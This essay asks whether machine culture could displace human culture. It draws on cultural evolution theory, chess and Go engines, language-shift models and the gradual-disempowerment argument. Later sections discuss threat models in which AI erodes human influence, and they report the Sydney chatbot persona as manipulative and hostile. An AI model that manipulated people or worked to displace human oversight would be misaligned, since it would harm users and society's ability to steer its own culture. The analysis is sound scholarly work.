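# Could machine culture displace human culture, and what would human-machine coevolution require?

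## Culture, cultural evolution and machine culture

Researchers who study cultural evolution use the word "culture" for whatever people learn from one another rather than inherit through their genes, such as beliefs, practices, skills, values, works and techniques. For most of history, humans carried out every step of that learning. Someone made up a story, someone else retold it, and listeners remembered or forgot it. Machines have since taken over some of these steps, first with search engines and later with recommenders, chatbots and image generators. Whether they could take over enough steps to displace human culture depends partly on what machines can do and partly on how culture spreads and changes.

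### What counts as culture

No definition of culture is generally accepted. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cultural Evolution*, philosophers and others have argued for about a century over what evolves in cultural evolution, with few signs of consensus. *Machine culture* (Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) defines culture broadly, as information that can affect individuals' behaviour and that they acquire from others through social transmission. This includes lullabies, prejudices, rules of grammar and ways of sharpening a saw.

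In everyday speech, "culture" tends to mean novels, music and painting. The broad sense is better here because machines now write software and predict the shapes of proteins as well as producing art. A society that could no longer make its medicines without machines would have lost a good deal of know-how, and the narrow sense leaves out that loss. Scholarly usage also supports the broad sense. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cultural Evolution* (2009) lists artefacts among cultural traits, along with practices, skills, beliefs, desires and values. A steel knife counts because people learn from others how to make and use one.

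The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's web page *Machine Culture* limits culture to information that individuals acquire from "other members of their species". Taken literally, that would exclude anything a person learned from a chatbot and make machine culture impossible by definition, although the same page later describes generative software as an active participant in making culture. Brinkmann and colleagues, several of whom work at that institute, instead write "other individuals", which leaves whether machines take part as a question for evidence.

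### How culture evolves

Cultural evolution is the change of this learned information over time. It happens as new versions of a cultural item arise (variation), people pass them on (transmission), and some become more common while others disappear (selection). A cultural variant is one version of a word, tune, method or belief. Variants compete in that people adopt one in place of another.

Suppose every household in a village cooks the same bean stew. One cook runs out of onions and uses leeks, another misremembers how much salt to add, and a third borrows a neighbour's way of baking pies and puts the stew under a crust. The village now has several variants, which came about through accident, mistake and the recombination of two recipes.

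Next, people pass the recipe on. A daughter watches her father cook the stew, a guest asks how to make it, or someone writes the recipe down. The copies are rarely exact. A child who only watches may leave out soaking the beans overnight because she can't see why it matters. Brinkmann and colleagues cite research in which learners preserve more when someone teaches them in words than when they only observe. The research also finds that the number of people who share a piece of knowledge affects how well it lasts. Writing knowledge down slows its loss further.

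The last part is selection. Some households take up leeks because they are cheap, or the crust because it tastes good. These are reasons of content. Others copy the most admired cook in the village or do what most of their neighbours do. These are reasons of context, which have little to do with the stew itself. After fifty years, nearly everyone bakes a leek stew under a crust, though nobody planned it. Chance also affects which habits survive. If the only family that soaks its beans moves away, soaking vanishes without anyone having rejected it. Biologists and students of culture both call this drift.

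Large historical shifts can begin with variation, transmission or selection. Brinkmann and colleagues illustrate this with Europe between 1300 and 1600. Gunpowder arrived from China and added a new variant to warfare, the printing press changed how culture was transmitted, and the Renaissance taste for classical models changed what people selected.

*Half a century of quantitative cultural evolution* (Fogarty, Kandler and colleagues, 2024) describes the correspondence between cultural and biological evolution as real but inexact. *How Darwinian is cultural evolution?* (Claidière, Scott-Phillips and Sperber, 2014) objects more specifically that models treating culture as a matter of selection, though they have brought substantial progress, idealise away the constructive side of transmission. A learner rebuilds a recipe from what she saw and what already makes sense to her, rather than duplicating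 it as a cell duplicates a gene. The three-process account largely survives this objection as long as "transmission" does not mean faithful copying, but the identity of the learner becomes important. If minds rebuild what they receive, a chain of people will tend to change a recipe towards forms that people find easy to remember, and a chain that includes machines may change it in a different direction.

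Cultural selection favors the variants that people adopt, whether or not those variants benefit anyone. A saltier stew that brings guests back for more can spread through the village while raising everybody's blood pressure. Adoption and benefit often coincide, since people have some ability to notice what helps them, and many researchers credit culture with the success of the human species. They diverge when the features that get a variant adopted differ from those that would make it useful. For example, Brinkmann and colleagues note that information about threats, or information that disgusts, holds attention particularly well in experiments where people pass a message along a chain, and this advantage does not depend on the message being true.

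Institutions can produce the same gap. *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* proposes that competitive systems select practices by a proxy, a summary measure that acts as fitness does in biology. If universities hire by the number of papers, for instance, habits that produce many papers will spread through science whether or not they produce knowledge.

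One check on this is that a custom that badly weakens a group may disappear when a more successful group absorbs or replaces it. This process is slow and works only where differences between groups last. A more basic check may be that cultural variants have so far needed living people to carry them. According to one argument, this need is the main reason culture has served people at all.

### What machines add

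Brinkmann and colleagues define machine culture as "culture mediated or generated by machines". They use "machines" to mean artificial intelligence (AI) systems, which can perceive, plan, or learn from data, so a printing press does not qualify. Culture is machine-mediated when a machine affects who comes across a cultural variant, or in what form, as when a streaming service recommends a folk song to a stranger. It is machine-generated when a machine produces the variant, as when a music model composes a melody. If a streaming service then recommends that melody, it is both generated and mediated.

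Search engines were among the earliest cases of machine culture, and they mainly affect selection. They rank pages by a relevance score that typically draws on the pages' popularity. A villager who cooks what most neighbours cook follows much the same rule, but a search engine applies it to millions of people at once.

Recommenders also affect selection, as well as transmission. Content filtering matches new items to what a customer has already bought or watched. Collaborative filtering looks for overlap between users. If two people have liked the same films and albums, the program may offer one of them a book that the other enjoyed. Other recommenders suggest people rather than things, and so change who learns from whom. Brinkmann and colleagues cite research on the "who to follow" feature of X, formerly Twitter, which favoured accounts that were already the most popular. In their account,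 recommenders add no variants of their own. They may do so indirectly, however, because writers and musicians adjust their work to suit what the ranking will distribute.

A chatbot contributes mainly to transmission. Its developers train it on an enormous body of human text, so a person who asks it how long to soak beans gets a reworked version of what other people wrote. It stores knowledge like a book and answers questions like a teacher. It also rebuilds what it passes on, as human learners do, but tends to change it in different ways. Chatbots handle languages and communities poorly when they have little training text for them, and Brinkmann and colleagues warn that people who use chatbots to polish their prose could erode the distinctive features of those languages. A chatbot can also contribute to variation, for example by composing a recipe that nobody has cooked.

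Game-playing systems provide the clearest examples of machine-made variation. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program for the board game Go, beat the champion Lee Sedol in four games out of five. Its 37th move in the second game broke sharply with established practice, and the program had estimated the chance of a human playing it at 1 in 10,000. AlphaGo had first learned from a database of human games, but its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned only by playing against itself, starting from random play. In three days it completed 4.9 million games, rediscovered strategies that people had developed, and found better ones.

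Human Go players learned from AlphaGo. The quality of professional players' decisions barely changed between 1950 and 2016, then rose abruptly. Researchers measured quality with an open-source variant of AlphaGo Zero, so some of the rise could reflect players choosing moves more like those of similar programs. But imitation does not explain all of it, because players also began to make moves unlike both earlier human play and AlphaGo's.

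*Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (2025) studied such transfers in the laboratory. It compared 15 human-only populations with 15 in which three of the eight first-generation players were machines. In the practice phase, the machines trained on 1,000 problems and the humans on six. Strategies the machines discovered could pass to later human generations and persist among them. The study also raises the possibility that some strategies are too hard for people to preserve, in which case people would have to keep relying on machines for them.

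### When no human stands between the steps

People still play a part in all four cases. They write the pages that the search engine ranks, and Go professionals decide which of AlphaGo's moves to study. People also select among the machines, as Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026) emphasise in *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*. People choose one commercial model over another, and they rate answers so that developers can train a model to give the kind people like. This selection gives humans real influence, but what spreads can still differ from what helps, because raters may reward an answer for being pleasant.

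A language model could write ten thousand versions of the stew recipe, a ranking program could put some of them at the top, and developers could train the next model on the pages that ranked highest. As long as readers choose among the pages and cook from them, human taste still influences the result. If software agents fetch the recipes and another model scores them instead, the loop is closed, meaning that machines work on machine output with no human input between the steps. Variants still arise, spread and get selected, but without anyone tasting the food.

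AlphaGo Zero ran a loop of this kind. It generated moves, tested them in play and learned from the results, with no human involvement between games. But people had chosen the game and written its rules, and those rules determined who won. No such rules determine whether a recipe, a political slogan or a style of prose succeeds, so it is much harder to predict what selection would favour in a closed loop of slogans. Brinkmann and colleagues conjecture that where machines learn from machine-made content, the selection of that content could become the main driver of cultural evolution. In 2023 they expected a hybrid culture, produced jointly by human and machine intelligence.

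Researchers disagree about how large a break this would be. According to *Technohybridism* (2026), Farrell, Gopnik, Shalizi and Evans argued in 2025 that a large model is a cultural and social technology and belongs in the same group as print, writing, bureaucracies and markets. On this view, machines extend a long series of inventions through which people organise what other people know. In *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture*, Guilbeault, Srinivasa Desikan and Evans (2026) accept this description but still expect evolutionary dynamics without precedent in human culture, because the same machinery both measures a culture and produces more of it. The two positions are compatible, since a market is also a human technology and can still produce outcomes that none of its participants chose.

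### Butler's letter of 1863

The worry that machines could displace humans is older than the computer. On 13 June 1863 *The Press*, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed a letter titled "Darwin Among the Machines" and signed Cellarius. Its author was Samuel Butler, an English sheep farmer in the colony who later became a novelist. In the letter, reprinted in his *Canterbury Pieces*, Butler described machines as a new kingdom of life, descended from the lever as animals are from simpler forms. He wrote that machines had developed through their usefulness to people, as plants and animals had through natural selection. He concluded that humans were creating their own successors and would eventually be to machines what horses and dogs are to humans.

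It is hard to tell how seriously Butler meant this. He ends the letter by calling for every machine to be destroyed at once, and adds that if this is impossible, human servitude has already begun. Two years later he replied to himself in the same newspaper, arguing that it was a mistake to treat machines as separate beings because they were extra limbs of the human body and the chief way human beings advance. He returned to the first idea in his novel *Erewhon* (1872), and then told Darwin, in a letter of 11 May 1872, that he had only meant the chapter on machines to show how a little ingenuity can defend an absurd proposition.

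Whether or not Butler meant it seriously, his letter of 1863 argues that "it is reasonable to suppose that the machines will treat us kindly". He reasoned that people generally treat their livestock well because they live off it, and that machines would likewise depend on people to feed them, repair them and produce their young. He put the condition more coldly in *Erewhon*, where people need not worry about their happiness as long as they remain "in any way profitable to the machines". Butler saw that this hope might fail, because the dependence would last only until machines developed reproductive organs of their own. Machinery already helped to make machinery in 1863, but he thought that day was very remote. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) has since tested Butler's hope formally.

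## What it would mean for human culture to be displaced

Butler imagined machines taking the place of humans as the ruling species. A culture can lose its place in more ways than a species can, and people who expect machines to displace human culture do not all have the same loss in mind. Suppose that programs that write music spread through a country. Human culture there could lose ground in five respects:

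- Production: machines write most of the new songs.
- Attention: people spend most of their listening hours on songs that machines wrote.
- Influence: what people write, play and choose makes little difference to how the country's music sounds a generation later.
- Understanding: people can no longer work out how the new music is made or what it means.
- Practice: people stop singing, playing and composing.

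Production and attention can be divided into human and machine shares, which one could in principle measure by counting songs and hours. People have influence to the extent that different choices on their part would have led to a different culture, and nobody can rerun history to check. Understanding and practice are abilities and habits, which people can lose without machines gaining anything.

Any of these losses can occur without the others. Someone could upload a million machine-made songs that nobody listens to, which would transform production without affecting attention. People in a country could also listen only to human recordings from the 1970s while forgetting how to play the guitar.

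### Chess after the engines

Chess players have lived with superior machines for longer than most people have. Garry Kasparov lost to IBM's computer Deep Blue in 1997, and chess programs, known as engines, now beat every living grandmaster (Sherwood News, 2024). The technology site TechSpot puts the engine Stockfish's rating at about 3653, nearly 800 points above the peak of Magnus Carlsen, the top-ranked human. Taken at face value, that gap means Carlsen would score about one point in a hundred games against Stockfish.

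Even so, people play more chess than ever on Chess.com. The site had 100 million members in December 2022 and 250 million early in 2026, according to the company's own *Chess.com Reaches 250 Million Members* (2026). Many registered members may no longer play, so the number of games is better evidence. *State of Chess* (2026) reports that people played 23,035,551 games against one another on the site on 17 February 2026.

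Spectators have stayed with human players too. The New Indian Express' *The rise of chess watchalongs* describes fans in India who paid 350 to 500 rupees to watch the 2026 world championship match together, although the official stream was free. These events are small, but the fans chose to watch humans even though two engines would have played better chess. People may prefer human players partly because engines make poor opponents. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) notes that playing against engines became less fun and less instructive as they overtook the best humans.

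Chess engines attract little attention compared with their influence on how people play. In *How the AI Revolution Impacted Chess (1/2)*, Joshua Doknjas traces changes in preparation, opening theory and middlegame ideas to engines inspired by AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess by playing against itself. Masters now often play their first 10 to 20 moves from memory, following sequences they have checked with an engine, and TechSpot reports that draws among top players have become more common. Magnus Carlsen and Fabiano Caruana drew all 12 classical games of their 2018 world championship match.

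It is less clear how many new ideas the machines have contributed. The economists Julio González-Díaz and Ignacio Palacios-Huerta found that at least one player, who has the highest classical rating in history, adopted ideas from AlphaZero. One is that advancing the pawn at the edge of the board is often better than people had thought. Tyler Cowen, who discusses their paper in Marginal Revolution's *AlphaZero Ideas* (2022), accepts that there were new ideas but thinks they explain only a small part of the overall improvement in play. He gives far more weight to the internet's role in finding good players.

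Players have also found ways around the engines. Some grandmasters choose moves that an engine rates as slightly inferior, because their opponents will not have prepared for them. Rameshbabu Praggnanandhaa won a game this way at the 2024 Candidates Tournament, which selects the challenger for the world title. FIDE (2026), the international chess federation, has since launched an official world championship in freestyle chess, which randomises the starting position and so makes memorised openings useless. Engines still affect these decisions, since a surprise is a departure from what engines recommend, but people decide the rules.

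Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, extracted concepts from AlphaZero that seemed to go beyond existing human knowledge of chess. They taught these concepts to four top grandmasters, who got better at solving positions that illustrated them. The sample was tiny, and the gap in understanding may be wider for weaker players. *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans* (2025) finds that an engine's evaluation often has limited practical value, because a position may be winning only for someone who can find a precise series of best moves.

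Human chess has therefore lost some influence and perhaps some understanding, but practice and attention have held up. Tournament rules protect it by forbidding engines during play, and spectators want to know which person will win. Human practice has no comparable protection where people want the result rather than the contest, so it may not hold up as well there. Few patients, for example, care whether a human discovered their medicine.

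### Machine authors and machine readers

If machines make 99% of all works but humans choose every work they see, machines have almost completely displaced human culture as measured by share of production. People could still be creating as much as they ever did, because machines would reach that share by adding 99 works for every human one, even if human output stayed constant.

People might also keep a great deal of influence over culture they don't make themselves. A pigeon breeder can produce a new breed over many generations by choosing which birds to pair. If machines make more of whatever people pick, human taste could steer machine culture in a similar way.

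A bird breeder can look at all the birds, but a listener can't hear every song that machines write. If machines write a million songs and a program offers a listener ten to choose from, the program has rejected 999,990 before the listener rejects nine. Human choice also has less influence if the makers ignore it, or if people acquire their tastes from machine-made songs. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues observe in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that culture shapes human preferences as well as reflecting them. So even if humans choose everything they see, judging their influence also requires knowing who drew up the list of options and whether their choices affect the next list.

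If humans wrote everything but only software read it, software would determine which reports, stories and job applications to reward or pass on. Writers would learn which phrases score well, and after enough rounds they might have no idea why those phrases succeed. Kulveit and colleagues expect a partial version of this world. As AI systems make up more of the audience, human creators may cater mainly to them, as some already cater to the quirks of recommendation algorithms.

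If people wrote everything and software selected what others saw, the writers would keep some influence, because software can only select from what they produce. But machines would still have displaced people to some degree, and counting authors would miss this. People may have more influence if the roles are reversed, with machines writing and people selecting. The share of works that machines produce is therefore a poor measure of who controls a culture, even though it is the easiest number to collect.

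### Relative and absolute disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could erode human influence over the economy, culture and the state without a sudden takeover. They distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the economy, relative disempowerment means that people make a shrinking share of decisions, though they may stay rich or become richer. Absolute disempowerment means that they struggle to meet basic needs although the economy as a whole is wealthy.

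Under relative disempowerment, human-oriented culture may flourish more than ever and yet become marginalised. In this scenario, machines make most entertainment and teaching material for people, while human creators serve niche markets or direct the machines. Many people have AI companions, advisers and therapists. Kulveit and colleagues worry that people would be far less able to steer culture, and so less able to keep harmful ideologies and compulsive content in check, though they do not consider the scenario obviously bad in itself.

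Absolute disempowerment in culture takes two forms. In one, culture changes too fast for people to follow, and they neither contribute to it nor benefit from it. In the other, culture harms them, for example when networks of AI systems use people as a resource in ideological battles those people barely understand. Until now, an ideology that ruined its followers tended to run out of them, but AI systems could keep such an ideology going.

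Relative disempowerment is mainly a loss of influence, accompanied by a smaller share of production. Absolute disempowerment adds a loss of understanding and a loss of benefit, which can occur separately. A patient can benefit from a drug that no human understands, and a slogan that everyone understands can start a war. Showing that people had become absolutely disempowered would therefore require evidence that machine culture had stopped benefiting them, as well as evidence that it had exceeded their understanding.

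Kulveit and colleagues illustrate the relative kind with the cultures of many Indigenous peoples in North America. Modern tools have helped Indigenous artists make more elaborate traditional art, and digital media have spread cultural knowledge more widely and strengthened ties between tribes. These cultures are in some ways "more vibrant and expressive than ever", they write, but are marginal within modern states.

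The comparison supports the claim that a culture can be inventive and productive while having little influence over the society around it. It is much weaker as a forecast, because Kulveit and colleagues describe a future in which human culture becomes marginal through competition, while prospering throughout and without anyone attacking it. Indigenous cultures in North America became marginal because settlers and governments took their land, broke treaties, and sent children to boarding schools that punished them for speaking their own languages, and because epidemics killed a large part of the population. Much of their present flourishing is a recovery from these events. The comparison also leaves out the Indigenous languages that no longer have any speakers.

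Another difference is that the dominant societies in North America were human. Indigenous people could learn their languages, argue in their courts and win back some rights, including forms of self-government, and outsiders could come to admire and buy Indigenous art. Machine culture might offer humans better opportunities than these, since companies build machines to please their customers, or worse ones, since a machine audience need not value human works at all.

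### A model of language shift

Researchers have studied one kind of cultural loss, the shift from one language to another, with mathematical models. Abrams and Strogatz (2003), in *Modelling the dynamics of language death*, treated two languages as rivals for speakers. They assumed that everyone speaks exactly one of the two, that anyone can meet anyone else, and that a language attracts people through its number of speakers and its status. In the notation of *Microscopic and Macroscopic Simulation of Competition between Languages*, which chooses the unit of time so that a rate constant drops out, the model is:

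dx/dt = (1 − x) x^a s − x (1 − x)^a (1 − s)

In this equation, x is the fraction of people who speak the first language, 1 − x is the fraction who speak the second, and dx/dt is the rate at which x changes. The relative status of the first language, s, lies between 0 and 1 and represents the social and economic opportunities the language offers. The second language has status 1 − s. The first term is the rate at which people switch to the first language, and the second is the rate at which people leave it.

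The exponent a determines how strongly a language's size affects its pull. If a is 1, the pull is proportional to size. If a is greater than 1, small languages attract disproportionately few people, and speakers switch languages more slowly overall. *Agent Based Models of Language Competition* (2010) describes this as resistance or inertia.

Abrams and Strogatz fitted the model to data from 42 regions in Peru, Scotland, Wales, Bolivia, Ireland and Alsace-Lorraine, and found that a was roughly constant, at 1.31 with a standard deviation of 0.25. In the model, two languages cannot coexist stably when a is above 1, and one eventually drives out the other. Having many speakers gives a language only limited protection. Quechua still had many speakers in Huánuco, Peru, but its low status was driving a rapid shift to Spanish.

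A worked case shows how a majority can lose. The first group grows when the first term of the equation exceeds the second, which simplifies to:

s / (1 − s) > ((1 − x) / x)^(a − 1)

Let 90% of people belong to the first group and let a be 1.31. The right-hand side is then (1/9)^0.31, or about 0.51, so the group grows only if s is above about 0.34. Below that value it shrinks, despite outnumbering its rival nine to one. The rival therefore needs roughly twice the first group's status to start winning people over. If s is 0.30, people join the first group at a rate of 0.026 of the population per unit of time and leave at 0.031. As the group shrinks, it needs more status to recover, about 0.43 at 70% of the population and 0.5 at half.

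The threshold is sensitive to the exponent. If a is one standard deviation lower, at 1.06, the group of 90% starts to shrink once its status falls below about 0.47. If a is one standard deviation higher, at 1.56, the group doesn't start to shrink until its status falls below about 0.23.

Applied to machine culture, the model's first group would be people who turn to other people for songs, stories or advice, and its second would be people who turn to machines. Even a large majority in the first group today would then be weak evidence about the long run. If machines offered enough extra convenience, that majority would shrink, which would make human sources even less attractive.

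### People who speak both

The basic model leaves out bilingual people. Applied to machines, it leaves out most people who consult a chatbot, because they also talk to their friends. *Interlinguistic similarity and language death dynamics* (Mira and Paredes, 2005) added a bilingual group to explain Galicia, in north-west Spain, where most people spoke both Galician and Spanish. An extra parameter, k, represents the similarity of the two languages. When the population loses someone who speaks only one language, k is the probability that a bilingual replaces them, rather than someone who speaks only the other language.

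Mira, Seoane and Nieto (2010), in *Importance of interlinguistic similarity and stable bilingualism when two languages compete*, ran this model from 10,000 random starting points for each of many combinations of s and k. They found that both languages can survive, but only alongside a stable bilingual group, which requires k to exceed about 0.35. Similar status also helps. In some cases a very small difference at the start decides the outcome. With s at 0.53 and k at 0.55, the second language dies out if 84% of people initially speak only the first language, 15% only the second and 1% both. It survives if those shares are 83%, 15% and 2%.

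Whether a language survives also depends on how bilinguals influence others. Seoane and Mira (2017), in *Modeling the life and death of competing languages*, review a rival model by Minett and Wang in which only monolingual speakers attract others, and one language always dies. Heinsalu, Patriarca and Léonard modified it so that bilinguals also attract people. Both languages then survived if monolinguals saw bilinguals as sufficiently representative of the other language and if few people left the bilingual group. In *Bilingualism beyond a transitional state and its societal stability* (2023), the low-status language survives for every parameter value considered, though sometimes only among bilinguals. The model in *Identity-Based Language Shift Modeling* (2025) can produce cycles in which the groups grow and shrink in turn.

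These related equations give very different results, so the prediction depends heavily on what the modeller assumes about bilinguals. It also depends on the data. Mira and colleagues estimated a status of 0.26 for Galician and predicted that it would eventually die out, though they expected bilinguals to last beyond the next century. Seoane and Mira report a later fit with a status of 0.46, which is compatible with stable coexistence.

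The bilingual models suggest that people who use both human and machine culture need not end up using machine culture alone. A novelist who drafts with a chatbot may still teach others to write, and read their work. In these models, high similarity between human and machine works would favour coexistence, but it could also make coexistence hard to identify. Mira and colleagues question whether two very similar languages are still two languages if one survives only among bilinguals. Likewise, if nobody can tell the human part of a song from the machine part, we may be unable to tell whether human culture is coexisting with machine culture or has been absorbed by it.

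Two languages can also coexist when their speakers have little contact, as when mountains or water separate them in the spatial models that Seoane and Mira review. The ban on engines in chess tournaments similarly sets aside a space where people compete only with people. Abrams and Strogatz also mention the option of raising the weaker language's status through policy, education and advertising, as Quebec has done for French.

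### Where the analogy fails

Models of language competition assume a fixed number of people, so one language gains exactly the speakers the other loses. This assumption fits attention reasonably well, because people have only so many hours in a day, but it does not fit production, because machines can add any number of works without removing any human ones.

The numbers do not carry over either. A language is useless without someone to talk to, so its appeal depends strongly on how many people speak it. A good song remains good if few people write songs, although a songwriter may then struggle to find teachers and an audience. We therefore have no reason to expect an exponent of 1.31 for songs or advice. Status is even harder to define. *Principles of parametric estimation in modeling* describes giving such parameters an explicit meaning as a tough problem even for languages. The basic model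 also holds status constant, whereas machines have improved a great deal within a few years. It assumes that the two languages never change, but human and machine works borrow from each other all the time.

The most serious failure would be for humans to lose influence over culture. When a Scottish village gives up Gaelic for English, its people lose something of great value, but they go on coining words, telling stories and arguing in English, and their children help shape what English becomes. Either language needs people to speak it, while machine culture may be able to continue without them. That possibility is the starting point of the main argument for expecting humans to lose influence.

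## The argument that culture serves humans only while it needs them

The dependence argument starts from the fact that culture has always needed people to spread it. A belief that killed everyone who held it would leave nobody to teach it, so the customs and beliefs that last have mostly been ones that people can live with. If machines could do the teaching and learning, a culture might harm people and still spread. Kulveit and colleagues make the fullest case for this. Their reasoning about culture rests on six premises:

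1. Culture has always needed human hosts, meaning people who learn it, use it and pass it on.
2. This need has limited how much harm culture could do to people.
3. AI can replace people in creating, passing on, selecting and consuming culture.
4. Competition favours replacing them.
5. Once culture can spread without people, nothing keeps it good for them.
6. People would not correct the drift in time.

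If all six premises are true, people will lose most of their influence over culture, and culture may come to harm them. The first two concern the past and are the easiest to defend, while the rest are largely predictions.

### Blackmore's third replicator

The British psychologist Susan Blackmore first made a similar argument in a 2008 lecture, according to her web page *Tremes*, and set it out at more length in *Temes* (2010). She uses "replicator" to mean information that something copies. Genes were the first replicators. When early humans began to imitate one another, they started copying a second kind, which she calls memes, using Richard Dawkins's term for songs, skills, theories and anything else that people pick up by imitation. The third kind is digital information that machines store, copy, vary and select. She called these temes, short for technological memes, and later tremes.

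Blackmore expected the human role to become less significant as temes multiplied. But she acknowledged that people still did most of the varying and selecting in 2010. Her main example of machine selection was the search engine. One reader wrote to her that the internet let him connect ideas in ways he could not have imagined 15 years earlier. She doubted that this involved temes yet, because he still wanted and chose the information himself. The crucial step, in her view, would come when artificial systems looked for information for their own purposes.

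Many researchers deny that culture consists of replicators. Blackmore quotes Peter Richerson and Robert Boyd, two leading theorists of cultural evolution who reject the idea, and a former enthusiast for memes accuses her of handwaving in the blog post *Dreams of memes and replicator machines* (2009). But the dependence argument requires only that cultural variants compete and that their success depends on who learns them, not that they are replicators.

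### What the need for human hosts has prevented

Culture still depended on people after they invented writing. A scroll can lie in a cave for two thousand years and outlast everyone who could read it, but it can't make another scroll, and it has no effect on anyone until someone reads it. *Cognition spaces* (2026) accordingly describes memes as passive replicators which, for most of human history, could exist only in biological minds and social institutions. The first premise is hard to dispute as a claim about the past.

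Kulveit and colleagues think culture's need for humans had two effects. Useful cultural variants, such as crafts, currency and ways of settling disputes, often spread because the communities that had them did well. Variants that severely weakened a community tended to disappear when that community lost out to its rivals. In *Why You Don't Believe in Xhosa Prophecies* (2026), Jan Kulveit, the paper's lead author, illustrates the second effect with a disaster in southern Africa.

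In 1856 a young Xhosa woman named Nongqawuse reported a vision. The ancestors of the Xhosa would come back to life with finer animals and expel the British, but only if the living first slaughtered their cattle and got rid of their grain. An epidemic was already killing the herds, which made the prophecy easier to believe. According to Kulveit, about 400,000 cattle died and, a year later, about 40,000 people had starved to death. The survivors had to seek help from the British colonists.

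Nobody seems to believe the prophecy today, and Kulveit explains this with an idea from epidemiology. A disease that kills its victims too quickly has little chance to spread, so a milder one may reach more people. In his view, ideologies have faced a similar trade-off, and the most harmful ones that last tend to hurt outsiders. Dependence on human hosts also limits culture in ways so familiar that people overlook them. Cake recipes don't kill the cook, for example, and none is millions of words long, because nobody could pass it on.

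The prophecy may have died out partly because people could see that it had failed, and not only because many believers died. Many others survived the famine and could have gone on believing, but the dead had not risen and the British had not left. People cannot check in the same way a belief that promises a reward in heaven or in the distant future.

Human hosts have therefore limited culture in two ways, by needing to survive and by judging what they receive. The need to survive is a weak limit. It did not prevent slavery, religious wars or foot-binding, and Kulveit and colleagues describe its protection as far from perfect. Judgement limits culture more in everyday life, as when a family drops a stew that tastes bad. People also judge culture deliberately, through schools, criticism and the moderation of what others publish. Machines that carried culture could remove the survival limit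 while people went on judging, so the dependence argument must show more than that machines can keep an idea alive.

### Sydney and the glue pizza

Kulveit and colleagues call AI the first technology that could replace human thought in every role it plays in cultural evolution. Their main example of a pattern that machines carry easily is a chatbot persona. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes called itself Sydney. As Sydney, it was emotionally volatile and defensive about its identity, and could be manipulative or hostile. Users posted these conversations, journalists wrote about them, and developers train later models on text that includes the posts and articles.

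Models from other companies can now produce Sydney too. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B behaves similarly after a few lines of prompting, and companies usually adjust their commercial chatbots to prevent this. Kulveit and colleagues accept that Sydney has done little harm, but suggest that it could be an early example of a cultural strain that succeeds because machines can easily represent and reproduce it.

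Sydney is decent evidence that machines can pass on a pattern no one designed, but much weaker evidence that they can do so without people. Users coaxed Sydney out and found the results entertaining enough to share, and people at AI companies later decided to keep it from customers. Sahoo (2026) goes too far in claiming, in the short workshop paper *Memetic Capture*, that the training loop and not humans propagated the persona, since the same paper describes the users who sought it out. Part of the resemblance between models may also come from novels and films about unstable computers, which are full of similar characters and which developers also use to train models.

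Kulveit's essay also describes a recipe that spread among AI systems. In May 2024, Google's AI advised people to put glue in their pizza sauce if the cheese slid off, a tip that came from an 11-year-old joke on Reddit. A journalist made the pizza and wrote about it, and according to Kulveit, AI systems were soon citing the article and recommending an eighth of a cup of glue. He points out that human cooks would never have settled on this recipe, which is true, but nothing suggests that people adopted it from the AI systems, which could not taste it.

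### Large models as cultural technologies

The third premise also conflicts with the view that large models are cultural and social technologies, like print and markets. Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) argue in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, published in *Science*, that people should not think of the models primarily as intelligent agents, because the models work by letting people use information that other people have gathered. A price, for example, condenses what many producers and buyers know into a single number, so a baker can respond to a bad harvest without having heard of it. Large models condense an enormous body of text and images in a comparable way and let people rework it.

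On this view, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is dealing, through a machine, with thousands of earlier applicants, millions of other letter writers, and the tens of thousands of workers whom companies have employed to rate models' answers. In *AI as Social Technology* (2026), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Farrell and Shalizi repeat that treating large models as self-motivated agents in the making is a category error. They describe the chatbot's user as having a social relationship with the people who wrote its training text, under the illusion of dealing only with a machine.

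The dependence argument may survive even if large models are not agents, because a system can do harm without wanting anything. Farrell and colleagues themselves give an example of harm that nobody intended. Central banks reduced the financial economy to a few key variables and paid little attention to the housing market, where instability built up until the crisis of 2008.

A more serious objection is that models still rely on people for their text, ratings and prompts. On this view, culture has not left its human hosts and has only gained a new way of moving between them. But Farrell and colleagues were describing the large models of early 2025, and they see no reason in principle why a future system could not investigate the world and revise its beliefs as people do. AlphaGo Zero had already learned Go without human games, though Go has fixed rules and a clear winner. James Evans, one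 of Farrell's three co-authors, has since written with Guilbeault and colleagues about agents built on chat models. They argue that one cannot infer AI's effects on cultural evolution from how well it imitates people.

Machines also depend on people in a more basic way. Blackmore said in 2010 that humans were still needed to run the power stations. An ideology that spread among machines and killed everyone would soon leave the machines without electricity, so the survival limit would hold until machines could maintain themselves. This is a version of Butler's hope that machines would treat people kindly because they needed them. Lo and Zhao also find that growing AI autonomy weakens this protection. Even while the protection lasts, it covers people only as workers. A machine culture could keep engineers and the farmers who feed them healthy while ignoring everything they wanted to sing, read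 or believe.

### Who replaces the audience?

Kulveit and colleagues give several reasons to expect that people will hand culture over to machines. AI can produce songs and stories cheaply and tailor them to each person. It can also supply more patience, affection and advice than most people can get from one another. As more conversation and entertainment passes through AI, those who avoid it will find it harder to take part, much as it is hard to go through a lawsuit without a lawyer. Kulveit and colleagues expect organisations that resist these pressures to eventually lose out to those that give in.

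These pressures are strong where machines would replace writers, teachers and editors, because replacing them saves wages. But audiences provide the income, so a streaming service that replaced its subscribers with software would lose revenue and save nothing. Competition would therefore push people out of the audience only if they had little left to spend, or if machines had budgets of their own.

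Kulveit and colleagues predict the first of these, since people who can no longer earn wages will have less to spend. Tom Davidson, who studies the risks of advanced AI, disagrees in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He accepts that wages would disappear but says people would still own companies and other assets. They could have AI systems invest for them, and governments could tax whatever the machines earned. He expects wealth to become very concentrated, but argues that humans will dominate the demand for culture as long as they have far more money than AIs, even if machines supply nearly all of it.

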